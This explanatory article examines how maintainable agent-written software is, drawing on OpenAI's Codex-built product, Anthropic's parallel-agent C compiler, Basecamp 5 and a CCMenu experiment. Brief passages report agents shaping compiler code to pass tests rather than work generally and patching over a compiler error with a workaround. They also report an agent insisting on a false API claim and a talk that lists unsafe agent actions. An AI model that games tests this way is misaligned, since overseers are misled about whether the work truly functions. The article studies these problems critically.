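# Maintainability of software written by coding agents: system design, copied conventions and the cost of cleanup

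## What maintainability means and how a coding agent sees a codebase

Maintainability is how easily whoever works on a piece of software next can understand, correct and extend it. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023, as quoted by arc42, a project that publishes reference material for software architects, defines it as a product's capability to be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". For most of the history of programming those maintainers were people, but coding agents now do a growing share of the work. Coding agents are language models that read and edit a project's files, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, files and instructions. Two widely used harnesses are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI.

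A coding agent works on a codebase, meaning all the source files of a product. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find bugs unaided in 100 open-source projects, which average 1,026 files and 292,000 lines of code, not including tests. The largest has 1.9 million lines. Inside the files, programmers write code as functions, named pieces that take some input and return a result, and group related functions into modules.

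### A discount in three places

A small web shop, for example, gives members 10% off a basket of 100 euros or more, and everyone else 5%. It needs this rule on the basket page, at the checkout and on the invoice. The tidy way is to have all three use one discount function in a pricing module. But three developers (or three sessions of an agent) built them months apart, and each wrote the rule from scratch. For members, the basket page subtracts 10% from the total, while the checkout multiplies the total by 0.9. The invoice module works out the reduction item by item, rounds each item's reduction to the cent, and uses the word "rebate" throughout.

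Each of these arrived as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the project, and each looked fine on its own. The shop also has a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results. For a member buying two items at 60 euros each, the tests expect a price of 108 euros on the basket page, at the checkout and on the invoice, and all of them pass.

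Then the owner raises the members' discount to 15%. A developer searches the code for "discount", finds the basket page and the checkout, changes both and updates their tests. The search misses the invoice module, which uses the word "rebate". That module's test still expects 108 euros and gets it, so the whole suite passes, but the customer pays 102 euros and receives an invoice for 108.

Even a developer who knows about all three copies has to make three edits, update three tests and re-read three places. The ISO 25000 portal's page *Maintainability* divides maintainability into parts, and the shop does badly on at least two of them: modularity, where a change to one component should have minimal impact on the others, and analysability, which covers how well a maintainer can work out which parts need to change. A test of prices would not detect either problem.

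The shop could have had a rule against this, such as "the pricing module computes every price, and other modules call it". A system's architecture is its division into parts, together with the rules for which part may depend on which. When code gradually drifts away from those rules, programmers call it architectural erosion. The repair is refactoring, which means changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour. Here that would mean replacing three calculations with one, but the existing calculations don't always give the same result. If a member buys three items at 33.34 euros, 10% of the total is 10.00 euros, but the invoice module rounds each item's 3.334 down to 3.33 and gets 9.99. Whoever merges the calculations has to decide which result is right, and may have to ask an accountant.

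Programmers call the future work that such a shortcut creates technical debt, a metaphor from the programmer Ward Cunningham. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a new feature that would take four days in clean code but takes six in a confusing structure. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clean up the code are the principal. For a single feature, cleaning up first takes nine days in total, against six without the cleanup. For three similar features, it takes 17 days against 18. Fowler points out that interest on a bank loan accrues with time, whereas this interest is due only when somebody has to change the code. If the shop never touches its discounts again, the three copies create almost no extra work. Fowler also thinks that nobody can measure these amounts objectively, since all three figures are poor estimates.

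In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende, who reviews changes to a million-line project more than fifteen years old, argues that maintainability still matters even if an agent can rewrite a module in minutes. Old code has been through review, testing and real use, whereas someone must verify a rewrite from the beginning. Users also come to depend on details that no one promised them, such as the order of items in a file. And clear boundaries in code reduce how much an agent or human has to read before making a change. This is one practitioner's argument, and he offers no measurements, but the point about reading matters a great deal for agents.

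### Counting paths, smells and copies

Some of what makes code hard to change is countable. Here is the shop's rule as a short function in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def discount(total, is_member):
    if total >= 100:
        if is_member:
            return total * 0.10
        return total * 0.05
    return 0
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Here it is 3, because baskets under 100 euros, large baskets from members and large baskets from non-members each take a different path. A quick way to calculate it is to count the decision points, here two `if` checks, and add one. The formal method draws the function as a graph and calculates arrows minus boxes plus two. This function has six boxes (two checks, three results and an exit) and seven arrows, so its complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. Adding a coupon, a holiday sale and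 a special rule for one country, each with a single `if`, would raise it to 6.

Thomas McCabe, who introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976, advised programmers to split any function that scored above 10. The measure is a rough guide, because complex functions also tend to be long, and many studies that compare functions of similar size find no significant link between complexity and bugs.

It also misses the problem in the shop, because each of the three copies has a low score and the problem is that there are three of them. Duplication like this is a code smell, the term programmers use for a pattern that is not itself a bug but makes code harder to understand or change. Bergmann (2026), in *Code smells, explained*, describes smells as warning signs and credits the term to the programmer Kent Beck. Fowler and Beck's chapter on smells includes "Duplicated Code", "Long Function" and "Shotgun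 Surgery". *Code Smells Taxonomy*, a handout on a Duke University course site, explains Shotgun Surgery as having to modify many classes (bundles of data and functions) to make a single change. The 15% discount is a small example of this. Fowler and Beck decline to say exactly when a smell calls for action, arguing that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition".

Static analysis tools, which check source code without running it, can still do a first pass. They count paths, flag repeated blocks and report forbidden dependencies between modules. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, builds on such checks with two measures: structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in highly complex functions, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal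 and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 academic and practitioner sources, cites comparisons in which static analysis tools disagreed about what counts as real technical debt, so their results need some care. A tool that looks for repeated lines would probably miss the shop's three formulas, which share hardly any text. Human reviewers can't be relied on to catch such problems either, because, as the review notes, the problems often cause no immediate failure and are easy to overlook.

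### How an agent makes a change

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In its example of fixing failing tests, the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. So apart from what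 it learned in training, the model's only information about the codebase is the text in that prompt.

The context window limits the size of the prompt. It is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model can handle in one call, including its output. As a long session nears this limit, the harness compacts the history, replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the session.

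Now give an agent the shop owner's request. It searches for "discount", and the search returns the basket page and the checkout. It reads those files, changes 10% to 15% and runs the tests. Two fail, because they still expect the old price, so it updates them. Everything passes and it stops. For an ordinary request, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context, and nothing in this run suggests that it needs more. The invoice module never entered the prompt. (A hurried human makes exactly the same mistake, of course. But a human who has worked at the shop for two years may remember the invoices.)

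Coding agents differ in how much they read, even on the same tasks. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classifies every action in 143,209 recorded runs, most of them on Python projects. On 110 shared tasks with the same basic harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8 actions per task on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 47.6. File reading made up a little under a third of the actions for both models, or roughly four reads per task for Sol and thirteen for Opus 5, though a single action can print more than one file. Opus 5 fetched only a chosen range of lines in 57.7% of its reads, against 6.9% for the older Opus 4.6. Pass rates are a poor guide to these differences. In each of 60 pairs of agents whose success rates lay within one percentage point of each other, the two agents differed measurably in how they searched, read,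 edited or tested.

Narrow reading works well when the request points to the right place. In SWE-sweep, the best agent that Lieret and colleagues tested fixed 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs without hints. On a subset of 684 bugs, the same model fixed 75.3% when given the original bug reports. Finding the bugs was the hard part. Three discount calculations that all give the expected answer don't prompt a bug report, so an agent gets no such help in finding them.

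Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation on memory, two things carry over between sessions: instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a team writes down its project's rules, and notes that the agent saves for itself. The model receives both as context, but nothing forces it to follow them. The shop's team could write "the pricing module computes every price" in an instruction file, which would make a fourth copy less likely but not impossible.

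In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents five requests in a row on real Python libraries, each in a fresh session that built on the code left by earlier sessions. In the first round, the agents looked at 83.6% of the existing library functions that the reference solution used. By the fifth round, they looked at only 35.4%. Over the five rounds, the share of projects in which an agent had rewritten existing logic rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while the rate of passing tests barely changed. The study covered only five libraries and 75 chains of requests, but duplication grew in all eight combinations of model and harness.

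The same experiment shows that missing context can't explain all of this. The agents opened nearly all of their own earlier functions in every round, but the share they used fell from 83.9% in the second round to 69.1% in the fifth. Ma and colleagues then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, received about its earlier work. It reused 30.0% of its own relevant functions with no notes, 67.8% with a short list of what existed and where, and 29.2% with the complete source code pasted into the request. The list came with explicit encouragement to reuse and the source code did not, so some of the gain may come from the encouragement. With the list, the agent also opened about half as many files and found less of the library's own code.

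The loop favours solutions that fit the files the agent has read, because those files are its main evidence of how the project does things. An agent that has read only the invoice module will therefore tend to extend the item-by-item rebate. The final check is the test suite, which covers current behaviour. The loop doesn't account for how hard the code will be to change later unless a person, an instruction file or an extra check makes it do so.

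### Design, copying and cost

Three questions about agent-written code are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether the system's overall design holds, for example whether the pricing module still computes every price after fifty agent sessions. Experienced developers can judge that by reading the code, and static analysis can check it where someone has written the rule precisely enough.

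Another issue is what the agent copies. Suppose the shop adds gift vouchers and the agent needs the discount rule a fourth time. It may call the checkout's version, imitate the invoice's, or write its own. A precedent is a choice already in the code that an agent can copy. To find out how strongly precedents influence agents, a researcher has to change the surrounding code and keep the request the same. An agent can copy a sound pattern faithfully and still produce a bad design by using it in a module where it does not belong.

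Maintainability can also be measured by the hours, money or new bugs that later work involves. Fowler's account of interest implies that ugly code does little harm if nobody touches it again, so counting code smells cannot measure this. Somebody has to make the next change and record what it took, ideally on both the messy code and a clean version of the same program.

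## OpenAI's million-line product and the Friday cleanup

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a new product in an empty repository and ruled that no human would write any of its code. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer on the team, described the project in *Harness engineering*, published on 11 February 2026. According to Lopopolo (2026), Codex CLI generated the folder structure, formatting rules and application framework from a few existing templates. It also wrote the first AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file for agents. Apart from those templates, every precedent that an agent could copy therefore came from an earlier agent session.

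Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, infrastructure, documentation and internal tools. The team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

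An engineer on this team describes a task in a prompt and runs Codex, which opens a pull request. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and keeps revising until all the reviewing agents approve. Humans may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that with this much output "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less.

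### Fridays

Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and the code drifted. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" by hand, until this stopped scaling. The volume of code was probably the reason. On average, one engineer's agents produced about 17 pull requests a week, or more than 11,000 lines, which is more than anyone can read carefully in a day, let alone repair.

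Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan, which is almost always better to pay off in small, continuous amounts. Fowler's point that messy code does little harm while nobody changes it no longer holds once agents copy that code. If an agent adds gift vouchers to the web shop and models them on the invoice's item-by-item rebate, the old mess spreads to new code even though nobody has touched the invoice module. The longer a bad pattern stays, the more copies somebody has to find later. The case for daily cleanup therefore depends on how strongly agents copy existing code. Lopopolo reports what his team saw, without a controlled comparison.

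### A short file that points to longer ones

The team first tried putting all of its guidance into one big AGENTS.md. The file took up room in the context window that the agent needed for the task and the code. With so many rules marked as important, agents imitated nearby code instead. The rules also went out of date, and it was hard to check automatically which ones still applied.

The replacement is a table of contents about 100 lines long, much like the short list of functions that helped more than full source code in Ma and colleagues' experiment. It points to a folder of documents that includes design decisions, plans in progress, finished plans and a list of known technical debt. Another document grades each part of the product for quality. The agent starts every session with the short file and opens other documents as needed. The team moved decisions from chat threads and people's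 heads into this folder because the agent can only use information it can open. Linters (static analysis tools that check files against rules) verify that the documents link to each other and are up to date. A recurring agent looks for pages that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

### Layers and linters

An agent can ignore an instruction file, so the team also chose an architecture that a program could check. Each business area of the product, such as the app's settings, has the same six layers in a fixed order: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime, UI. Going by the usual meanings of these names, Types describes the shape of the data, Config holds settings, Repo reads and writes stored data, Service contains the business rules, Runtime runs them, and UI draws the screens. Lopopolo writes that code may only depend "forward" through the layers. He gives no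 code example, but the order makes sense only if later layers may use earlier ones but not the reverse. Login, connections to outside services, usage measurement and the switches that turn features on and off enter through one interface, called Providers. Custom linters and structural tests reject any other dependency, and Codex wrote the linters too.

Suppose the web shop followed these rules. An agent working on the invoice, in the Service layer, needs to print a price as "€102.00". It finds a function that does this on the basket page, which belongs to the UI layer, and imports it. The code works and the price tests pass. Then the linter runs, and its message might look like this (the wording is invented):

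```text
service/invoice.ts imports formatPrice from ui/basket.ts.
Service code must not depend on UI code.
Move formatPrice to the shared utilities package and import it from there.
Do not copy the function. See ARCHITECTURE.md.
```

The model's next prompt therefore includes the fault, the rule and instructions for the repair. The agent moves the function, runs the linter again and carries on. Without the repair instructions, the agent could pass the linter by pasting the function into the invoice module, which would follow the layering rule but create a duplicate.

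The team wrote its error messages for this purpose. It also has linters for naming, logging, maximum file size and some reliability requirements. Within those limits the agents have a lot of freedom. For example, they must check the shape of data where it enters the system, but may choose how. Lopopolo says companies normally postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but thinks a team using coding agents needs it early.

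The layer check would still pass the shop's three discount calculations, because each could be in the Service layer of a different business area and have only permitted dependencies.

### Golden principles

To address problems like duplication, the team wrote what it calls "golden principles" into the repository. Lopopolo gives two examples. Agents should use shared utility packages instead of writing their own helper functions, so that each rule is defined in one place, and they should not guess the shape of data. If the shop receives customer records from another company's system, the code has to validate each record on arrival, or use a library that already defines the format, rather than assume that a field called "member" exists and holds yes or no.

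Background Codex tasks run on a regular schedule to scan the repository for departures from these principles, update the quality grades and open small refactoring pull requests. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. A minute is probably enough to check that a stray helper has been replaced with the shared one, but a reviewer is unlikely to notice in that time if the two versions differ slightly, as the shop's discounts did by one cent. The post doesn't report how often an automatic refactoring changed what the product does.

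New rules often come from failures. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo describes an urgent alert caused by a missing timeout, the limit on how long a program waits for a reply. He would ask Codex in the team's chat to add the timeout and to change the reliability document so that every network call must have one. That document can then be the basis for a test or a reviewing agent's instructions. One interviewer worried that a permanent rule would catch cases that deserve an exception. Lopopolo answered that the team had learned to let agents push back in its prompts. Early on, the coding agent gave in to every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes never settled. The team then told reviewing agents to lean towards merging and coding agents to defer or reject comments when appropriate.

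ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a later talk by Lopopolo, adds that engineers gave each fix the cleanup jobs proposed a thumbs up or down with comments, which the next run took into account. The original list of principles grew out of a single discussion page with 100 to 150 comments. The summary also describes the Friday sessions as long meetings in which engineers listed what they disliked about the week's code and looked for ways to avoid giving the same feedback twice. If that is right, some of the Friday work went into writing rules, and the automatic jobs did not eliminate that work.

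### What the team reported later

By the April interview, the pace had risen to five to ten pull requests per engineer per day. Most human review now happened after merging, on a sample of the code, though a person still had to approve a basic test of the app before each release. The repository had about 500 separate packages for a team of seven, which Lopopolo called excessive by normal standards. He justified it by counting each engineer as ten to fifty people, because each runs so many agents.

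He also told Latent Space that he had often lost track of what the code looked like. A colleague's agent once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the app, and he didn't know. The team met for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep everyone up to date. He still spent the most time steering the model on the hardest refactorings, such as breaking up large tangled parts of the system. The background jobs handle small departures from known rules, but in April a person was still needed for redesigns, where nobody yet knows the right boundaries.

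Later that month, *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) described Symphony, a system the team built to assign an agent to every open task on its task board. On some OpenAI teams, merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks. The agents sometimes got a task plainly wrong, and the team responded by adding guardrails rather than correcting the result by hand. Engineers still handled ambiguous problems by working directly with Codex.

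ZenML gives a later figure of 70 pull requests per engineer per week, up from 3.5 per week. The 3.5 per week looks like a mistake, since Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 per day, which would make the rise about fourfold rather than twentyfold. Merged pull requests are a poor measure of maintainability because the cleanup agents open pull requests too, so a codebase that needs more repairs will have a higher count.

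InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a November talk by Brian Yang about ChatGPT's advertising product, which Codex agents also built without human-written code. Yang still listed "slop" among the failure modes, along with unsafe actions by agents, and advised other teams to adopt the method gradually.

### How far to trust the account

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the project's success because it sells Codex, and outsiders can't check whether the architecture has held because the code is private. In her response, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out this interest and says OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should. That criticism is a little too strong, because the post describes agents that start the app, reproduce a bug, and record one video of the bug and another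 after the fix. But the post gives no figures for bugs, failed refactorings or the hours a typical change took early and late in the project.

The post contains no cost figures either. In the interview's introduction, the hosts of Latent Space estimated that a billion tokens a day, the usage Lopopolo recommends, costs roughly $2,000 to $3,000. Lopopolo told them that the first month and a half went ten times slower than if he had written the code himself, because the team had to build tools and smaller components before the agents could produce whole features.

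It is also hard to tell which remedy worked, because the layers, the documents, the golden principles and several new versions of the model all arrived within the same few months, and no second team built the same product without them. The team started with an empty repository, which is easier than adding rules to an old codebase. Böckeler suspects that adding such a harness to old code would feel like running static analysis there for the first time and "drowning in alerts". Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over without a similar investment, and writes that the team doesn't know how the coherence of a fully agent-generated system evolves over years. Five months is a short time in software maintenance, and the engineers who set the rules were still there to explain them.

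### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic published a comparable experiment in the same month, with far less human steering and with public source code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

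No agent was in charge. Each one worked in its own copy of the repository, claimed a task by writing a small text file so that no other agent would take it, and merged its changes when it finished. Then a new session started with an empty context. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. Unlike a new office product, a C compiler can be compared with an established competitor, and he used GCC, a standard compiler, to find the files his agents' compiler was getting wrong.

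Even so, near the end the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added features. Carlini responded with stricter automatic checks on every change. But he reports that he tried hard to remove the compiler's last limitations without fully succeeding, and that new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He calls the quality of the Rust code "reasonable" but nowhere near what an expert would produce.

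Carlini's agents also kept writing functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design as an experienced Rust developer would and restructure the code. He doesn't report how much either agent improved the code. Unlike OpenAI's team, the design critic had no rule to compare each piece of code against, just a role and a general instruction.

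The overall design held up better than the details. Lattner (2026), who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* and found a classic structure in place from the first major commit (a saved set of changes). He compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build. It is hard to tell how much of this the agents worked out unaided, because compilers have had roughly the same architecture for decades and the model's training data included a great deal of compiler code. Carlini also specified some of the design, though he writes that he gave no detail on how to carry it out. He did not release his prompts, and Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, a post to a system safety mailing list, suspects that they contained detailed instructions from someone who knew compilers well.

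Lattner is more critical of choices inside that structure. He thinks several of them look like attempts to pass the tests rather than to build general components. He doubts that the compiler will handle programs outside its test suite well, and thinks its public list of bugs confirms this. Jones ran a few basic tests and found at least one optimisation, a step meant to make the compiled program faster, that has no effect, although the source contains code for it. A test that checks only whether the compiled program gives the right answer would pass with or without that step.

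## Basecamp 5 and CCMenu: what experienced developers found on reading the code

The teams at OpenAI and Anthropic each started with an empty repository, but most companies already have a product. David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owner and chief technology officer of 37signals, wrote the first code for Basecamp, a web application for organising projects, in 2003. Ruby on Rails, his framework for web applications, grew out of it. In a blog post from May 2026, Heinemeier Hansson (2026) announced Basecamp's fifth major version and said it had about a million users a day.

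Basecamp 5 has a new interface on top of code that the company began in 2013. In *DHH*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast On Rails, Hansson said that some files from that codebase would fit in Fizzy, a product his company had just written from scratch. By his account, the architecture had held up for thirteen years. Agents working on Basecamp had good code to copy, which should have made it one of the easier old codebases for them.

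### Designers without programmers

Before agents, designers at 37signals could draw a feature, but they sometimes waited up to three weeks for a programmer to build a version they could try with real data, and then discovered that the idea was wrong. Hansson says in *AI challenges in software development*, a July 2026 episode of the company's podcast, that agents removed this wait. A designer could describe a feature, let an agent build it, and use it on a test server the same week. Work on Basecamp 5 took about a year, and 37signals began using agents roughly halfway through.

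In the final sprint, which began in February 2026, the company let the designers finish features by themselves. Hansson explained in August, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *DHH*, that the designers knew what they wanted, so "let them vibe". Vibe coding means having an agent build software without looking at the code. He said each pull request could perhaps be justified by itself, but "taken all together" they "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers cleaned up the code by hand until it felt coherent again.

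The damage is hard to assess because Hansson doesn't name the features or say how long the repair took, and the code of Basecamp 5 is private. His descriptions also vary in severity. In June he said that the team didn't merge most vibe-coded work. In July he said they had merged such output directly "a couple of times" and ended up with "some technical debt". In August he said the architecture had been destroyed. These can all be true if the team made the worst merges early and became more cautious later, but I wouldn't put much weight on the August account.

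He explains that when a designer asks for a feature, the agent builds exactly that, in 700 lines of code where 35 could do. A programmer would have pointed out that a slightly different feature gives 90% of the benefit for 10% of the complexity, and the designer would usually have agreed. So when the designers worked alone with an agent, they lost someone who would argue with them about what to build, as well as someone to write the code.

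Hansson told On Rails that agents were also bad at following Kent Beck's advice to first make the change easy, then make the easy change. In a well-kept codebase, that often means refactoring before adding anything. Agents would write 1,200 lines around the existing structure when adjusting it would have cut the work to 20 lines. After enough of these additions, the designers got stuck in a loop where the agent broke two things, fixed one and broke three more.

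The company's eventual rule lets designers get a feature working however they can on a separate branch (a copy of the code that doesn't affect the product) and show it to colleagues. A senior programmer then reviews any change to the Ruby or JavaScript code. Sometimes none of the code is usable, because it works but would slow the product down, open a security hole or conflict with the architecture. The team then keeps the idea, the design and probably the page layout, and writes a new implementation. Hansson says that this is still much faster than the old process, and that Basecop 5 is a lot better because the team used agents. The agents were especially good at tracking down slow database queries, where developers can measure whether a fix worked.

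He also misses the better ideas that a designer and a programmer occasionally had while spending three weeks on one feature. Two days with an agent doesn't leave time for them.

### Five good changes, five ways to do one thing

Reviewers normally see the diff, the lines that a pull request adds or removes. Twenty diffs could each pass review and still leave the code in a mess. For example, five designers at the web shop might each ask an agent for a feature that depends on whether an order has left the warehouse.

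| Feature | How the code decides that an order has left |
|---|---|
| Cancel button | The order has a shipping date |
| Form for changing the address | The order's status is "shipped" or "delivered" |
| Daily "we're packing your order" email | The order has a tracking number |
| Customer service screen | The courier's system lists the parcel |
| Stock report | The shipments table has a row for the order |

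All five are correct, because the warehouse sets the date, the status and everything else at once when a parcel leaves. Each pull request is short, its tests pass, and a reviewer who reads it carefully on its own will find nothing wrong.

Then the shop lets customers collect orders in person. A collected order gets the new status "collected", with no shipping date, tracking number, courier or shipment. A customer can now collect a lamp and then cancel the order for a refund. The shop keeps emailing them that it is packing the lamp, and the stock report still counts the lamp. A developer who hears about the refunds might give collected orders a shipping date, which fixes the cancel button but leaves the other four features wrong. Searching the code fails here, as it did with the discounts, because the five pieces of code have no word in common.

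One function that answers the question, called by all five features, would have needed one edit. No single pull request contains the mistake of leaving that function out. The second pull request comes closest, because by then there is an existing check to reuse, but the diff doesn't show that check, so the reviewer has to remember it or look for it. Hansson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this is why he dislikes reviewing in a tool that shows only the changes. He opens the whole project in an editor so that he can check the files that the agent didn't touch but maybe should have.

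If the designers work at the same time, even that isn't enough. Each agent starts from a copy of the code without the other four features, so it has nothing to reuse. A reviewer could search the entire codebase for each pull request and find no duplicate if none of the others had been merged. Someone has to check for duplicates again after all five are merged.

Five human programmers could do the same, and Hansson says that many codebases turned into a "ball of mud" long before agents existed. But agents can deliver all five features on the same afternoon, whereas humans who take a week per feature tend to talk to each other in the meantime, and the fifth has probably seen the first one's work.

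### Would a better model have prevented it?

In September 2026 Hansson returned to the story in his opening keynote at Rails World, the annual Rails conference. According to FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a machine-made Japanese summary of the video, he said that 20 or 30 plausible pull requests had left the architecture as full of holes as Swiss cheese. 37signals decided that the technology wasn't ready and went back to having only programmers handle the code. He now calls that conclusion clearly wrong. He thinks everything would probably have worked as intended if they had waited a little for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. A few weeks before the keynote, the company stopped writing code by hand as its normal practice.

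His best evidence is Omarchy, his version of the Linux operating system. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wrote none of the code in its latest release, Quattro, by hand. In three months he merged more than 1,000 pull requests, many of them from people who aren't programmers or had never worked on an operating system. Agents review the requests and bring him the ones that need a decision. This looks like the February experiment on a larger scale. He is delighted with the result.

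Omarchy differs in some ways, though. It is little more than a year old, and he gave the interview days after Quattro came out, so nobody knows yet what it will be like to change in 2030. He also reviewed what he calls the shape of all the code, and every line of the critical parts. And contributors can add features to Omarchy as separate plugins. Its built-in calendar can't show your appointments, and within days users had written about 17 versions that do. Seventeen calendars inside Basecamp would be a disaster, but in Omarchy users pick the one they like, and no other code depends on it.

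A stronger model would surely help with part of the problem, since it may read more of the codebase before writing, notice that 35 lines are enough, or propose the simpler feature. But it can't reuse a function that exists only in someone else's unmerged branch. In the warehouse example, I expect a later pass over the merged code, like OpenAI's scheduled cleanup, would help more than using a stronger model for each change. Hansson doesn't report repeating the designers' experiment on Basecamp with a newer model, which would be the obvious test.

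Another, more radical answer is that messy code matters less than it used to. Hansson spent 25 years keeping code tidy so that a small team could easily make the next change. He now considers it an open question how far tidiness helps when agents make the changes. For now he thinks it does, since agents cost money for every token they read and a coherent system requires less reading. But according to komagata's (2026) summary of the keynote, *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約*, he argued that programmers need to reassess the value of shared abstractions, because agents make it easier to correct duplicated code and keep the copies consistent. A function that everything depends on can also become a bottleneck if dozens of agents work at once.

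I think this is half right. Typing the changes was never the hard part, and an agent could update all five warehouse checks in a couple of minutes, but it would first have to find all five.

### Adding GitLab to CCMenu

Unlike the Basecamp account, *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) includes code. Erik Doernenburg, a technologist at Thoughtworks, used agents to extend CCMenu, a Mac application that shows in the menu bar whether a project's latest automatic builds succeeded. CCMenu could already read builds from GitHub, a site that hosts code, and he wanted it to read them from GitLab, a competitor, too. He first tried this in summer 2025 with the code editor Windsurf and Claude Sonnet 3.5, then again with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

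He asked the agent for GitLab equivalents of three existing GitHub files and told it not to change the user interface. Most of the result was fine. Even the older model correctly handled GitLab's different response format and its use of "project" for a repository. The code compiled and looked good on a quick read.

The first fault was that the agent made the access token, the string that identifies a user, compulsory everywhere in the GitLab version. GitHub and GitLab both provide public information without a token. CCMenu is written in Swift, where the type `String?` means "a string or nothing" and the compiler requires the programmer to handle the "nothing" case. The GitHub functions for public information take a `String?`, while the function that lists private repositories takes a plain `String`, because that request is pointless without a login.

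Nobody noticed until the next step, when new interface code tried to list projects without a login and the compiler refused. Doernenburg, "being lazy", pasted the error message into Windsurf. Here are the original function, Windsurf's repair and the one that Doernenburg wanted:

```swift
// Original: a token is compulsory
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest

// Windsurf's repair, at the place that calls the function
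GitLabAPI.requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// The proper repair: one question mark in the function itself
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
```

The `?? ""` means "if there is no token, use an empty string". It compiles and more or less works. But the rest of the application represents a missing token as no value, so there are now two ways to represent one, and every future call to a GitLab function needs the same patch. The compiler also can't catch a missing token any more, because an empty string is a valid string. Any code that checks whether a token is present will treat the empty string as a token.

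This failure is odd because the right pattern was in the files that Doernenburg had told the agent to follow. The agent may have generalised from the private repositories function, though Doernenburg doesn't speculate about the cause.

The agent copied too much of CCMenu's handling of GitHub users and organisations. The two overlap on GitHub, and CCMenu has to allow for that. GitLab has no such overlap, but the agent started writing complicated logic for one anyway. If left in, that logic would have confused later readers, who would reasonably assume it was needed. Pointing the agent to the right page of the documentation wasn't enough to change its approach.

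The agent also repeated the logic for building web addresses in several places instead of calling CCMenu's existing functions. The copies were often incomplete. For example, a developer can set a different base address for testing, but some of the new code ignored that setting. The feature works for users, so nothing looks wrong until somebody points the app at a test server and some requests still go to the real one.

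The agent also suggested adding a cache, which stores earlier results so they don't have to be fetched again. Doernenburg saw no need for one, and the agent couldn't explain why it had suggested it. The app's purpose is to show the current status, and a cache could make it show an old one.

The last problem was a factual error. CCMenu shows a picture of whoever started a build. GitHub includes the picture's URL in its response about the build, but GitLab requires a second request. Both agents got stuck on this, and Claude Code argued at length that the URL was in GitLab's first response. Doernenburg thinks it had probably mixed up several requests described on one page of documentation. He wrote that part of the code himself.

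He caught the design faults in ordinary review, one change at a time. This is consistent with what I said about the warehouse, because the code that the agent should have reused or imitated was already in CCMenu, and he knew it was there. A designer at 37signals reading the same code would probably have accepted the empty string, as would most people who tested the app without reading its code.

Doernenburg now uses Claude Code regularly because Sonnet 4.5 needed less prompting and rework than Sonnet 3.5, though he still doesn't call its code high quality. Both models are now old. I'd guess the newest ones would get the question mark right, but I'm less sure about the cache.

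### Other developers' experience

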